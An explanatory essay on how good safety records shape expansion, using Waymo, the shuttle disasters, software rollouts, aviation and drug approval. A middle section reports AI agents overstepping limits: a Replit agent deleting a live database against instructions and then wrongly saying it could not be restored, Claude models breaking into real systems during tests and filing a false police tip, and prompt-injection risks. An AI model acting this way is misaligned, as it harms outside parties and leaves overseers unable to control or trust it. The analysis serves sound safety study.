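California's DMV banned Waymo's driverless cars from the state's freeways on 11 November. A spokesman told KQED that the cars posed "an imminent hazard to public safety" because they kept entering active construction zones, even after the restrictions and corrections that followed the May incidents (*‘Hazard to Public Safety’*). The ban covers driverless testing and passenger service, according to *DMV Grounds Waymo Robotaxis on California Freeways, Including LA* (2026). Waymo then suspended freeway rides in its other three freeway markets, Phoenix, Miami and Austin, but still tests on freeways with a specialist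 at the wheel.

On 19 November Waymo filed a recall covering 4,488 cars, apparently its entire driverless fleet. At the end of the month it was still working on a permanent fix and was keeping the cars off freeways in the meantime. Waymo filed a second recall the same day as the first, for a fault at intersections where police direct traffic by hand. It had already corrected that fault.

This failure clearly occurred in the expanded part of the service, since a car confined to surface streets never encounters ramp closures and freeway work zones at freeway speeds. It is less clear that Waymo's good record led it to expand onto freeways. The record probably made it easier to win the trust of passengers and officials, but freeways also make long trips much faster, so Waymo had a commercial reason to use them anyway. No public document shows how much weight the company or the DMV gave to the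 surface-street results.

Waymo also kept expanding elsewhere despite its trouble on freeways. In late October, while the closed-lane incidents were occurring, it added nearly 250 square miles of coverage in five markets within a week, according to *Waymo adds nearly 250 square miles of robotaxi coverage in 5 cities* (Lambert, 2026). The expansion could have been reasonable if the fault affected only freeways.

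### School buses

Waymo's trouble with school buses began with a software release dated 20 August 2025, which changed how the cars predicted what other road users would do. The software could now classify a car waiting for a stopped school bus as being in the way of the bus or another priority vehicle, and the car would drive on while the bus's red lights were still flashing. According to Waymo's filing in NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025), the feature for getting out of the way was older but had not caused this behaviour until the new release. Similarly, Knight Capital's old code was harmless until another change activated it.

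Waymo knew of 12 citations and no collisions from this fault. It installed a fix in all 3,067 affected cars between 5 and 17 November 2025, and filed a recall in December. The earlier software did not have the fault, so millions of good miles with that software could not have revealed it. Expansion may still have made the fault more visible, because Waymo had opened to the public in both Austin and Atlanta earlier that year and this was its first autumn there with schools in session.

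Waymo's cars kept illegally passing school buses after the update. *La NHTSA ouvre une nouvelle enquête sur Waymo* (St-Pierre, 2026) reports that schools recorded 19 violations in Austin and six in Atlanta. Austin's school district asked Waymo to stop driving while children were travelling to and from school. Topka, who directed NHTSA's defect investigations, asked the company whether it would comply and whether it had a fix.

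On 12 January 2026, a Waymo car in Austin passed a school bus that was picking up pupils. According to the NTSB's preliminary account, *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026), the car stopped correctly and sent a remote worker in Michigan a query about whether this was a school bus with active signals. The worker answered "No", and the car drove past. Five human drivers also passed the bus.

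In this case the software asked for human help, and the human made the mistake. The earlier correction may therefore have worked as intended without preventing the violation. According to Reuters' *US opens probe into 2,895 Waymo vehicles over school bus safety violations* (2026), NHTSA opened a query on 9 November 2026 into whether the recall had fixed the problem in 2,895 cars. The agency noted that most of the incidents came after Waymo said it had finished the update. Waymo replies that it has received no school-bus citations since March. That is encouraging, but a violation leads to a citation only if somebody records it and the police act on it.

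Remote help can also run short as a fleet grows. During a large power cut in San Francisco in December 2025, Waymo's cars treated most dead traffic lights as four-way stops but sometimes sent a remote worker a request for confirmation. So many requests arrived at once that workers fell behind, and cars waiting for answers blocked intersections. Waymo said it had adopted the confirmation rule out of caution in its early deployment and would now adapt it to its larger fleet. The company was therefore planning to reduce human checks as it grew, which may have been the right decision because the checks had caused the delay.

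### Low crash rates and new kinds of failure

Critics think Waymo has expanded too fast. TNW argues that as the service grows, its cars encounter unusual situations faster than the software can learn to handle them. It points out that construction is common on American freeways, so a service that couldn't reliably detect closed lanes wasn't ready to drive there.

Waymo emphasises that the three cars that entered the Route 101 closure did not hit or injure anyone, and has called the November episodes "largely isolated incidents". It describes the recalls as a normal part of refining its technology as it moves into more complex environments, and says its data show it is making roads safer.

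Waymo's data and its critics' complaint are compatible, because crash rates per mile stayed low while a new operating domain brought a new kind of failure. A car that enters a closed lane and leaves without hitting anything adds to the miles driven but not to the crash count.

Crashes in a new domain may barely affect a self-driving car's overall crash rate. Suppose the car has one-tenth as many serious crashes per mile as a human driver on surface streets, but just as many on freeways. If 5% of its miles are on freeways, it will still have about 85% fewer serious crashes overall. That average would be accurate, but a reader couldn't tell from it that the car was no safer than a human driver on freeways.

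Rivers reports 11 closed-lane incidents in October and November, none of which caused a collision or injury. With so few incidents, even if they were independent, that record would be consistent with a collision chance of up to about 24% each time a car enters a closed lane. The uncertainty is larger because the incidents were not fully independent: three happened on one day, probably at the same closure. A collision at freeway speed could kill a worker and would be more severe than most surface-street crashes.

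Driving in new domains doesn't explain all of Waymo's failures. The school-bus fault came from an update. In January 2026, a Waymo car hit a child who ran out from behind a double-parked vehicle near a school in Santa Monica, on the kind of street where Waymo had the most experience. According to NHTSA, the company reported minor injuries. Waymo said its car had braked to under 6 miles per hour and that, according to its model, an attentive human driver would have hit the child at about 14 miles per hour. By contrast, NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026* (2026) describes a May 2026 recall of cars that might slow down but not stop for flooded lanes on faster roads.

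Whether the wider deployment was riskier depends on what "riskier" means. Harm per mile appears to have stayed low. Total harm may have grown with mileage, but the service also replaced more trips by human drivers, who would probably have crashed more often. The freeway service was riskier mainly in the sense that Waymo had less evidence of its safety than the company's overall record seemed to provide. Waymo made this worse by resuming service on the basis of the June fix, which proved inadequate within about four months.

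California's DMV will lift the ban only when Waymo shows that its cars can reliably detect and respond to construction zones, emergency vehicles and other freeway hazards. Miles driven are a poor measure of this because most freeway miles contain no closure. Waymo would need about 3,000 varied encounters with closures, without an entry, to show with 95% confidence that its cars enter fewer than one in 1,000 of the closures they encounter. It could collect these encounters with specialists at the wheel if it also counted every time a specialist had to steer the car away.

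## Organisations that came to accept warning signs, and incidents with AI agents

Waymo twice restricted its freeway service soon after its cars entered closed lanes. NASA also had warnings before each of its two space shuttle disasters, but it kept flying. Diane Vaughan developed the idea of normalisation of deviance to explain the first disaster, the loss of the Challenger and its crew of seven on 28 January 1986.

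### Challenger and Columbia

The shuttle's booster rockets consisted of segments, and two rubber O-rings sealed each joint between them. The designers expected no hot gas to reach the rings, but after the second shuttle flight, in November 1981, engineers found that gas had eroded one. Vaughan's 1996 book on the launch decision follows what NASA and the boosters' manufacturer, Morton Thiokol, made of such findings:

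1. In early 1984, after more erosion, Thiokol calculated that gas could remove at most 0.090 inches of a ring. In the laboratory, a ring had still sealed with 0.095 inches missing, so NASA decided that erosion was no reason to delay a launch.
2. In January 1985, on the coldest launch so far, gas blew past the first ring in two joints. Thiokol called this undesirable but acceptable.
3. In April 1985, a ring in another joint lost 0.171 inches, nearly twice the supposed maximum, and gas damaged the ring behind it. That summer NASA made the problem a formal bar to launching, then waived the bar for each of the next six flights.
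4. On the evening of 27 January 1986, Thiokol's engineers advised against launching below 53°F. NASA managers challenged them, and Thiokol's own managers overruled them.

The next morning was close to freezing. A joint leaked, and the shuttle broke up 73 seconds after launch.

Vaughan found that the managers had mostly followed the rules, though many people blamed them for breaking rules to keep to a schedule. Until the last evening, engineers themselves had used test results to argue for accepting the damage, and they had gone through the proper reviews. Each decision relaxed the standard only a little, and each safe return made the next decision easier.

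Twenty-four flights without a disaster were weak evidence of safety, because they are compatible with a failure rate of up to about 12%. The joints on the last launch were also some 20 degrees colder than on any earlier flight, so the record didn't cover those conditions. All four of the coldest earlier launches damaged O-rings in the joints between segments, compared with three of about 20 warmer ones. But on the eve of the launch, the managers and engineers looked only at flights with damage, which showed no clear link to temperature without the undamaged flights for comparison.

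On 1 February 2003, the space shuttle Columbia broke up on its return to Earth and its crew of seven died. During launch, a piece of insulating foam had come off the fuel tank and made a hole in the left wing. NASA's design requirements did not allow debris to hit the shuttle, yet the investigation board found that foam had come off on 65 of the 79 flights with usable images. Because none of it had caused a disaster, NASA had come to treat foam damage as a routine maintenance issue. In October 2002, foam from the same part of the tank had hit a booster, and NASA flew again without fixing the problem. While Columbia was in orbit, engineers asked for images of the wing, but managers did not obtain them.

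The board drew on Vaughan's work and concluded that NASA had relied on past success instead of finding out why the foam came off. It also blamed years of tight budgets and pressure to keep to a launch schedule.

### Drift under cost pressure

The Danish safety researcher Jens Rasmussen argued in 1997 that such pressure can push an organisation towards an accident even if nobody becomes overconfident. In his model, an organisation works within three limits. It goes bankrupt if it crosses the first, its staff have more work than they will accept if it crosses the second, and it has an accident if it crosses the third. Managers cut costs to avoid the first limit, and staff look for easier methods to avoid the second. Both therefore push the organisation towards the third, usually without knowing exactly where it is.

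Rasmussen thought that multiple layers of protection could hide this movement, because removing one layer often has no visible effect. Suppose an AI agent makes a dangerous error once in 1,000 tasks, and two independent checks each catch 90% of errors. One error per 100,000 tasks then gets past both. If staff drop one check, the rate rises tenfold, to one per 10,000. But a team that runs 1,000 tasks has a 99% chance of seeing no harm with both checks and a 90% chance with one, so it could easily conclude that the second check was useless.

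If standards slip because success makes people confident, we would expect them to slip most after long periods without trouble and tighten after a scare. If Rasmussen is right, we would expect them to slip when managers cut budgets or deadlines approach, regardless of the safety record. NASA had both a run of successes and pressure to fly, so we can't use its history to tell the two explanations apart.

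### Looking back from a disaster

Vaughan and the Columbia board both worked backwards from a disaster. An investigator who does this will nearly always find a warning that somebody accepted, because large technical organisations routinely accept warnings. When Columbia flew its last mission, NASA had waivers in force for 3,233 items whose failure could have destroyed a shuttle. The shuttle programme had two disasters in 135 flights, so the great majority of those waivers never led to one.

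Vaughan knew that hindsight makes warnings look clearer than they were, so she tried to reconstruct how each one looked at the time. This makes her account of the individual decisions fairer, but she still chose the case because it ended badly. To measure how much accepting a warning adds to the risk, researchers would have to list accepted warnings before they knew the outcome, much as Danielsson and colleagues included calm years with no banking crisis after them.

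The evidence from software companies is weaker still. Luu (2015) argues in *Normalization of deviance* that these companies often come to tolerate bad practices, but the evidence consists of anecdotes from Luu's own career.

### Rehberger's argument about AI agents

Rehberger's 2025 essay is mainly about prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in something an agent will read, such as an email or a web page. Agents don't reliably ignore these instructions. According to Willison, who quotes the essay, Rehberger argues that companies still let agents take important actions based on text from strangers. Nothing usually goes wrong, so the companies confuse the absence of a successful attack with good security, and relax or drop human oversight because "it worked last time".

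Companies that do this are making a mistake, because an agent that nobody has attacked will have a clean record even if its defences are weak. Attackers also choose their targets, and an agent with access to a company's accounts is worth more effort than one that sorts newsletters. Giving an agent more access can therefore make attacks more frequent, whereas O-rings were no more likely to fail when more was at stake.

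It is less clear that companies generally make this mistake. Rehberger describes a tendency but does not count how many companies relaxed their controls after a good run. NASA gradually departed from a written standard, but many companies never had a rule against letting agents act on untrusted text, so they may have accepted the risk from the start. Some have also added protection, including the automated reviewers that Anthropic and OpenAI now use. A company that knows about prompt injection may reasonably accept the risk if its agent can only do small, easily reversed damage.

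### A deleted database and a cloud outage

In July 2025, the software investor Jason Lemkin was building an application with an AI agent from Replit, whose product lets people create software by describing what they want. His first posts about it were enthusiastic. On the ninth day, the agent deleted a live database with records of more than 1,200 executives, although he had told it not to change anything. It then wrongly told him that he could not restore the data.

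Lemkin's early enthusiasm fits the claim that success leads to riskier use, but the rest of the case does not. He had already caught the agent inventing data and told it to stop making changes, so he was tightening his control when the deletion happened. The agent could reach the live database because Replit's product did not yet keep it separate from a test copy, so its access did not depend on good earlier performance. Replit's chief executive, Amjad Masad, said the deletion should never have been possible, and the company began to separate the two databases automatically. The case of Summer Yue's inbox fits the claim better, because she gave an agent a bigger job after a successful trial.

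Amazon's cloud business had a comparable failure in December 2025. The Financial Times reported in February 2026 that engineers had let the company's coding agent, Kiro, fix a problem, and it deleted and rebuilt the system it was working on. This caused a 13-hour interruption to a service that customers use to track their spending. Employees told the newspaper that the agent had the same permissions as the engineer using it and that nobody else had to approve the change. Amazon blamed user error, saying that the engineer's permissions were too broad and that the same thing could have happened with any tool.

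By both accounts, the agent got its access through a person's permissions. The engineers may have let it work alone because it had done well before, but Amazon had also set a target for how many of its developers should use AI every week. The published facts don't show which mattered more.

### Intrusions during security tests

In July 2026, OpenAI disclosed that several of its models had broken out of an isolated test environment and entered the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Anthropic then searched the records of 141,006 runs of its own security tests. Its *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) reports that in six of these runs, Claude models had entered the real systems of three organisations. In September, the company disclosed a seventh run, from January, in which an early version of Claude Opus 4.6 had attacked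 outside systems.

The models were doing exercises that required them to find a hidden piece of information on a simulated network. Their instructions stated that they had no internet access, but they did, because of a misunderstanding between Anthropic and the outside company that had built the tests. Axios' *Anthropic's models compromised real-world systems during testing* (2026) names the company as Irregular. The models also ran without the usual safeguards against hacking, which is standard in tests meant to measure what models can do.

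A good record cannot explain the internet access, because nobody at Anthropic had decided to give it, but it might explain why nobody checked. In *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026), Anthropic admits that it had relied largely on a single layer of defence, the configuration of the test environment. It generally reviewed only a sample of test transcripts, after the fact, and its security work that spring had overlooked external test environments in particular. It had run security tests of this general kind since February 2025 without knowing of such an intrusion. Anthropic doesn't say that this record made it less careful, and it offers another reason, that a test containing only fictional targets can look harmless.

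That record was wrong, so any confidence based on it would have been misplaced. The table shows how long Anthropic took to discover the intrusions and a later case involving a police website.

| What happened | When | When Anthropic found it | Had the affected organisation noticed? |
|---|---|---|---|
| An early Opus 4.6 attacked outside systems | January 2026 | August or early September | Not disclosed |
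| Three other models entered the systems of three organisations | April 2026 at the earliest | 24 July | No, according to the two that Anthropic had reached by 30 July |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 sent police a false tip | 18 July 2026 | 28 September | No |

Anthropic also had warnings about the models themselves. In September, it attributed the intrusions partly to two tendencies, which it called biased reasoning and recklessness. The models explained away evidence that their targets were real, and they kept pursuing the task even when this could cause harm. Anthropic had described milder forms of both in earlier reports released with its models. In a risk report on Claude Mythos Preview, for example, it noted that it had seen the model take misaligned actions to complete tasks, and that its staff were using the model heavily for coding and other work.

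This part of the case most resembles the shuttle. Engineers saw a fault, recorded it, judged it tolerable and carried on, and a more serious form of the same fault followed. But there is no sign that Anthropic gradually relaxed its standard, or that it became less concerned because nothing had gone wrong. Its tests before release also gave no warning of misbehaviour this serious. None had put a model in a security exercise with conflicting evidence about whether the targets were real and no permitted way to finish.

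Haste is better documented. By spring 2026, Anthropic was creating training environments, the simulated tasks that models learn from, faster than its systems could check them. Human reviewers sometimes dismissed automated warnings about these environments as false alarms, so faulty ones stayed in use longer. The company suspects that such faults contributed to the models' behaviour in the tests, though it found no single cause.

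Anthropic did act on some warnings, however. In February it discarded three days of training after seeing signs that Mythos Preview was learning to cheat. In April, before it knew of any of the intrusions, it stopped all changes to its main training environments for about a month. During that time it flagged problems in more than 10% of the environments and reinstated those only after fixing them. An organisation that had simply come to accept warning signs would probably not have taken these steps.

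Anthropic's first explanation of the incidents shows how easily people can read too much into one good outcome. In July, Anthropic said that its newest model had stopped attacking once it recognised that its target was real. The company called this consistent with more advanced models behaving better, but said more tests were needed to be sure. Researchers later restarted the model from different points in the same run, and it continued the attack in most cases. The September report concludes that the model may have stopped by luck.

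The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body, reported a separate incident in August 2026. According to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026), Claude Mythos 5 took actions outside the scope of the test in nine of 43 runs and affected real people and organisations. In this case, the testers had deliberately turned on internet access, which was standard in their security tests at the time.

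Of the test incidents, this one comes closest to the claim that good early performance leads to riskier deployment. Testers may have kept allowing internet access because it had worked with earlier, less capable models. If so, the record of those models was a poor guide to how the new one would behave. But the institute could also have allowed internet access from the beginning to make its tests realistic. Outsiders can't tell which without the results of its earlier tests.

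CNN and The Indian Express reported in August and September that Meta and Google had also confirmed that their models entered real companies' systems during tests. Counting OpenAI and Anthropic, four developers had such incidents in one summer. Their models and records differed, so the way the industry ran security tests seems a more likely common cause than each company's confidence in its own models. The incidents also all happened in tests, which developers run because a model does not yet have a record that would justify trusting it.

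### A false tip to the police

In October, Anthropic disclosed a milder set of cases in *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026). Models ran commands on someone else's server, submitted real forms, reached restricted data or got around limits on their own tools. Some of the websites involved belonged to US government agencies. Anthropic said the cases it had found had "minimal real-world impact". According to Fortune's *Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026), the company attributes most of the cases to "persistence", where a model that can't complete a task works around a restriction instead of stopping.

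In the best-known case, Claude Haiku 4.5 was inventing and carrying out sample tasks on randomly chosen web pages. One page was about an unsolved murder in Philadelphia, and the model used the police department's form to claim that it might have information. Its instructions prohibited entering personal data, creating accounts, making purchases and submitting anything destructive, but evidently did not rule out a form like this clearly enough. *Anthropic Cuts Live Internet Access for Internal AI Tests* (The Hacker News, 2026) reports that the model sent the tip on 18 July, Anthropic discovered it 72 days later, and the police heard about it nine days after that. The website had marked the tip as spam, so it never reached investigators, but the police called the delay "unacceptable".

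Here Anthropic had meant the model to use live websites, at least in some of the tests, because it wanted to grade performance on real tasks. The company blames ambiguous instructions and badly configured test environments. Nothing it has published supports the idea that its developers thought Haiku 4.5 safe enough to need little supervision, though they might have, since the model had been on sale since October 2025. The order of the review also explains part of the delay. Rijo (2026) reports in *Anthropic cuts web access in all internal tests after 4 Claude workarounds* that Anthropic first searched its security tests for intrusions and only later searched ordinary tests for minor incidents. This order was sensible, but it left the tests that seemed least dangerous until last.

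### Deployments that went well

Companies rarely report giving an agent more access when nothing goes wrong, and leaving those cases out can reverse the conclusion. Suppose 10,000 companies let an agent work on their live data. Of these, 9,000 first run a successful pilot, and 45 of them (0.5%) later lose data. The other 1,000 skip the pilot, and 20 of them (2%) lose data.

| | Companies | Companies that lose data | Rate |
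|---|---|---|---|
| After a successful pilot | 9,000 | 45 | 0.5% |
| Without a pilot | 1,000 | 20 | 2% |

Companies with pilots lost data only a quarter as often as those without, even though 69% of the failures in the 65 incident reports followed a successful pilot. Someone who read only the reports might mistakenly conclude that early success is dangerous. If companies seldom mention their pilots when they report a failure, a reader will also underestimate how many failures followed one.

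Anthropic's investigations include some of the missing successes, but not enough information to calculate a useful rate. After finding the fourth intrusion, Anthropic searched about 481 million transcripts and found no other case as serious. Most of those transcripts came from work in which a model had no opportunity to attack a real system, so dividing seven runs by 481 million would make the risk look far too small. A useful rate would require the number of runs in which a model could reach the internet and had a reason to use it, which Anthropic has not published. Rijo points out that, for the October cases, Anthropic gave neither the number of incidents nor the number of transcripts it had searched. AISI's nine runs out of 43 do give a rate, but only for one model, with its safeguards turned off, on one exercise.

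## How staged rollouts have worked in software, aviation and medicine

Staged rollouts are designed to widen use after early success. An organisation releases something to a few users and moves to a larger group only if the results are good enough. Aviation and medical regulators have also counted deployments in which nothing went wrong, which nobody has done for AI agents. Their records help show whether organisations can expand because of good results without encountering failures that the early stages missed.

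### Canary releases and error budgets

Online services often fail because somebody has changed them. Thurgood (2018), in *Example Error Budget Policy*, attributes roughly 70% of outages at Google to changes.

Software engineers first try a change on a small part of a service, called the canary after the birds miners took underground because gas affected them sooner than people. The rest of the service keeps the old version as the control. Google's *Canarying Releases* gives the example of a new version that fails on 20% of requests. If it handles only 5% of traffic, the overall error rate is 1%, which engineers could mistake for ordinary noise. They have to compare the canary with the control to see the problem clearly.

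Google suggests starting with a small canary and watching for obvious trouble, such as crashes, then using larger ones to look for subtler effects. The canary also has to run under the right conditions, because some faults appear only under heavy load and a trial at a quiet time of day would miss them. Google's calculation leaves out incidents such as data leaks, which engineers can't undo by restoring the old version.

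An error budget limits how many failures a service may have before its developers must stop changing it. If the target is 99.9% success and the service receives a million requests in four weeks, the budget is 1,000 errors. Under Thurgood's policy, releases continue while the service meets its target. Once the service exceeds its budget, the team halts all changes except urgent repairs and security fixes until it meets the target again. The team must also investigate any single incident that uses more than 20% of the budget, even if the service is still on target. Google Cloud (2018) describes a freeze on new features as a last resort.

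Error budgets deliberately allow some risk compensation. A team whose service has been reliable can make riskier releases, so its error rate may rise towards the limit. This resembles Wilde's thermostat, except that the company has written the target down and can measure it. The method works well when failures are frequent and about equally harmful, but badly when one of the 1,000 permitted errors could do more harm than the other 999 together.

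Little public evidence shows how many failures canaries prevent, and outsiders seldom hear about the faulty changes they stop. The navigation company Waze estimates that canaries can prevent a quarter of its incidents, according to Davidovich and Chamley in *Canary analysis*.

### Updates that bypassed the stages

On 19 July 2024, an update from the security company CrowdStrike crashed about 8.5 million Windows computers, by Microsoft's estimate, and disrupted airlines and hospitals around the world. CrowdStrike's *External Technical Root Cause Analysis* (2024) explains how the fault got through:

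1. In February 2024, CrowdStrike added a way to detect a new kind of attack. Its definition listed 21 inputs, but the program supplied only 20.
2. The company's tests used a wildcard for the 21st input, meaning a setting that matches anything. The program never had to read the missing input, so the tests passed.
3. The first several updates that customers received used the same wildcard and worked.
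4. The July update required a specific value for the 21st input. The program tried to read a value that didn't exist, and Windows crashed.

An automated checker examined the July update but also assumed that there would be 21 inputs.

In a preliminary review published soon after the outage, CrowdStrike (2024) gave three reasons for releasing the update: the tests in March, trust in the checker, and "previous successful" deployments of the same type. This is unusually direct evidence that a good record influenced a decision. The company had stress-tested this type of update when it was new, but did not require the same testing for each later update.

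However, success doesn't explain why the update skipped the stages. CrowdStrike's report does not describe an earlier staged process that the company abandoned after good results. These updates were meant to counter new attacks quickly, and the company added staged deployment for them only after the outage. Earlier updates had reached a very large number of computers, but none had tested the 21st input. Releasing the update to a few ordinary computers first would almost certainly have revealed the fault, because such computers crashed soon after loading it.

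CrowdStrike withdrew the update within about an hour and a half, but staff had to repair many of the crashed computers by hand. It took until 29 July for about 99% of its Windows installations to be back online. CrowdStrike now releases updates of this type to successively larger groups, waiting after each step, and gives customers more control over when they receive them.

Cloudflare, whose network carries traffic for many websites, had a similar gap. It released new software first to its own employees and then to growing shares of its customers, and could reverse a release automatically. But changes to settings reached the whole network within seconds. Cloudflare's *Code Orange* (2025) says that such changes caused outages on 18 November and 5 December 2025. After the first outage, the company planned to stage settings changes too, but it had not finished doing so when the second occurred.

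The December outage began while engineers were gradually introducing protection against a newly discovered vulnerability. They noticed that an internal testing tool didn't support the change and turned the tool off with a kill switch, a control for quickly disabling faulty rules. Cloudflare (2025) reports that it had used the switch in earlier incidents, but never on this type of rule. The switch triggered a bug that had gone unnoticed for years. The outage lasted about 25 minutes and affected about 28% of the web traffic that Cloudflare handles.

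Google released new code in stages before an outage in June 2025, but the stages could not reveal the fault. In a report quoted by Willison (2025), Google explains that it introduced the code region by region from 29 May. The faulty part ran only after a certain kind of policy change, and nobody made one during the rollout. Somebody made one on 12 June, and the software crashed. ITPro's *Google pins weekend outage on "unexercised" feature* quotes Google as saying that a feature flag, which lets engineers turn on a new function gradually, would have exposed the problem in time. Knight Capital's early installations did not reveal its fault either, because nothing triggered the faulty code during them.

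Staging delays updates, which is a problem especially in security, because customers remain exposed to an attack until the protection reaches them. Cloudflare still concluded that it rarely needs to change its whole network almost instantly.

### Twin-engine aircraft over oceans

Aviation has one of the best-documented examples of expansion based on a good record. US rules long required twin-engine airliners to stay close enough to a suitable airport to reach it within 60 minutes on one engine.

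The US Federal Aviation Administration's rule *Extended Operations (ETOPS) of Multi-Engine Airplanes* (2007) describes how the agency relaxed this limit. It allowed 75 minutes in the Caribbean in 1977, 120 minutes in 1985 and 180 minutes in 1988. In 2000 it allowed 207 minutes for some flights over the North Pacific, and the 2007 rule made longer distances possible.

A combination of aircraft and engine normally needed at least 250,000 engine-hours of service and a low enough rate of in-flight engine shutdowns to qualify for flights up to 120 or 180 minutes from an airport. An airline also needed a year's experience with the combination before it could fly under the 120-minute limit, and another year at that limit before moving to 180.

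The table shows what the thresholds imply for an eight-hour flight if the two engines fail independently and the pilots need the full permitted time to reach an airport.

| | Up to 120 minutes | Up to 180 minutes |
|---|---|---|
| Permitted shutdowns per 1,000 engine-hours | 0.05 | 0.02 |
| Chance that one engine stops during the flight | 1 in 1,250 | 1 in 3,125 |
| Chance that the other stops before landing | 1 in 10,000 | 1 in 16,700 |
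| Chance of losing both | 1 in 12.5 million | 1 in 52 million |

The FAA raised the limit from 120 to 180 minutes but required an engine shutdown rate 60% lower. In this simple calculation, the risk of losing both engines falls by 76%. It would have fallen by 84% if the limit had stayed at 120 minutes, so the longer limit offset only about 10% of the reduction.

The FAA could not have waited for enough double failures to measure their rate directly. Single shutdowns were much more common, so investigators could count them and find their causes. At a rate of 0.02 per 1,000 engine-hours, a fleet has about five shutdowns in 250,000 engine-hours. Five events leave a wide margin of error, from roughly 0.006 to 0.047 per 1,000 hours, but approval also required manufacturers to correct the causes of the shutdowns.

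After approval, the FAA tracked the worldwide shutdown rate of each combination over the previous 12 months, and could order repairs or withdraw permission. Under the 2007 rule, a high rate at an individual airline is a reason to investigate. Suppose an airline has ten aircraft that each fly ten hours a day, and their true shutdown rate is at a limit of 0.01. The airline has about a 52% chance of at least one shutdown in a year, and a single shutdown would put its measured rate over the limit. If the FAA withdrew permission automatically, many small airlines would therefore lose it through bad luck. The FAA instead restricts an airline if several shutdowns point to a common problem that the airline has not fixed.

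Extended flights by twin-engine aircraft grew from fewer than 1,000 a month in 1985 to more than 1,000 a day in 2004, while engine shutdown rates fell by more than half. No airliner is known to have crashed on such a flight from independent failures of both engines. The FAA credits the rules for these flights with part of the improvement in engines. The record shows that safety can improve while such flights expand, but not how much the rules contributed, because engines would probably have become more reliable without them.

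The FAA's evidence was good partly because engines change slowly. Airlines use an approved type for many years, and regulators control modifications, so past engine-hours remain relevant to new flights. Even so, the agency later let manufacturers qualify new aircraft without service experience, beginning with the Boeing 777, if they showed through design analysis and extensive testing that the aircraft did not have the flaws found in earlier ones.

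The calculation's weakest assumption is that engines fail independently. Defense Daily urged caution about using low shutdown rates to justify longer distances, noting that even at 0.01 shutdowns per 1,000 engine-hours, a fleet making 1,000 eight-hour flights a day would have about one shutdown a week.

Fuel problems can stop both engines at once, however reliable each engine is. In 1983 a twin-engine airliner ran out of fuel over North America because too little had been loaded. In 2001 another lost its fuel through a leak over the Atlantic. Both landed without power, which the FAA considered extremely lucky. Its 2007 rule required low-fuel warnings on newly designed aircraft.

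The FAA's *Airworthiness Directives; The Boeing Company Airplanes* (2018) describes a different link between the engines. Blades in certain Rolls-Royce engines could vibrate and crack at high thrust. Pilots normally increase thrust on one engine when the other stops, so the first failure made a second more likely. If this made the second failure 100 times as likely, the risk of losing both engines would also rise 100-fold, even if the ordinary shutdown rate barely changed.

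After several single-engine failures and numerous findings of cracked blades, the FAA cut the ETOPS limit for the affected Boeing 787s from 330 minutes to 140, according to AINonline's *FAA To Lower ETOPS Limits on Some Rolls-powered 787s* (2018). The engines powered about a quarter of all 787s. The FAA skipped the usual public consultation and gave airlines three days to revise their flight manuals. Rolls-Royce's *Trent 1000 Package C ETOPS improvement* reports that the FAA later raised the limit to 180 minutes. The demotion rule worked here because somebody understood the cause and did not wait for the average shutdown rate to cross a threshold.

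### Medicines before and after approval

Drug companies test new medicines on progressively larger groups. FDA's *Step 3*, a guide by the US Food and Drug Administration, gives typical figures:

| Phase | Participants | Length | Drugs that move on |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 20 to 100 | Several months | About 70% |
| 2 | Up to several hundred | Several months to 2 years | About 33% |
| 3 | 300 to 3,000 | 1 to 4 years | About 25 to 30% |

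Multiplying these shares suggests that only about 6 or 7% of drugs get through all three phases. Many of the others fail because they don't work well enough rather than because they are dangerous.

Even the largest trials often miss rare side effects. *Safety population size and duration of exposure prior to approval* (Bouwman, Leufkens and colleagues, 2026) examined 498 medicines approved in the European Union from 2011 to 2023. The median number of people studied before approval was 1,787 overall and 333 for medicines against rare diseases. By the rule of three, a side effect that nobody had in trials of those sizes could still affect up to 1 in 600 and 1 in 110 patients, respectively.

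An international guideline recommends studying at least 1,000 people for medicines meant for long-term use, but Bouwman and colleagues found no explanation for that number. The median number of people studied across all new medicines was about 1,900 in 2011 and has generally been below 900 since 2017. Small trials can be reasonable when a disease is rare or patients have no good alternative, but they leave more of the safety testing until after approval.

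Regulators keep monitoring medicines after doctors start prescribing them. Downing, Shah and colleagues (2017) followed all 222 new drugs that the FDA approved from 2001 to 2010 (abstract in *Many Drugs Face Safety Issues After FDA Approval*). Of these, 71 (32%) were later withdrawn for safety reasons, received a boxed warning (the FDA's most prominent kind) or were the subject of an FDA safety communication. The first such event came a median of 4.2 years after approval.

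Drugs with accelerated approval had a rate of later safety events about 2.2 times higher than other drugs, after adjusting for other characteristics. *Postmarket Safety Actions for Novel Oncology Drugs Granted FDA’s Accelerated Approval* found that 36 of 52 cancer drugs approved this way from 2011 to 2020 had safety actions after approval. The higher rate could be due to less evidence before approval or to the kinds of drugs that qualify.

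Approving a drug can be the right decision even if it later needs a warning. Only three of the 222 drugs in Downing and colleagues' study were withdrawn for safety reasons, and waiting several more years would have denied the others to patients who benefited from them. Similarly, *How safe are new drugs?* counted 22 withdrawals, 19 of them for safety reasons, among 528 drugs approved in Canada from 1990 to 2009. But patients who took a drug before its warning had to decide without that information.

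Side effects are harder to count than engine shutdowns because they can look like ordinary illness. Suppose 20 in every 2,000 patients would have a heart attack each year anyway, and a drug causes one more. A doctor who sees the extra case cannot tell that the drug caused it. Regulators need data on many patients, and a good comparison group, to detect the increase.

### From GPT-2 to AI agents

In 2019 OpenAI used a staged release for GPT-2, a model that generates text, because it feared people would use it for spam and fake news. It published a small version in February, larger ones in May and August, and the full model in November. Each stage released a more capable model rather than giving more people access to the same one. Between releases, OpenAI and outside researchers studied possible misuse and ways to detect machine-written text. By November, OpenAI had seen no strong evidence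 of misuse.

That record was hard to interpret. People could download the model and run it on their own computers, so OpenAI could not track how often they used it or what went wrong, and could not take the model back. In August, two graduate students published their own version, about as large as the full model, which limited what OpenAI could achieve by delaying the full release. GPT-2 caused little known harm, so we can't tell from this case whether a staged release would have contained a serious failure.

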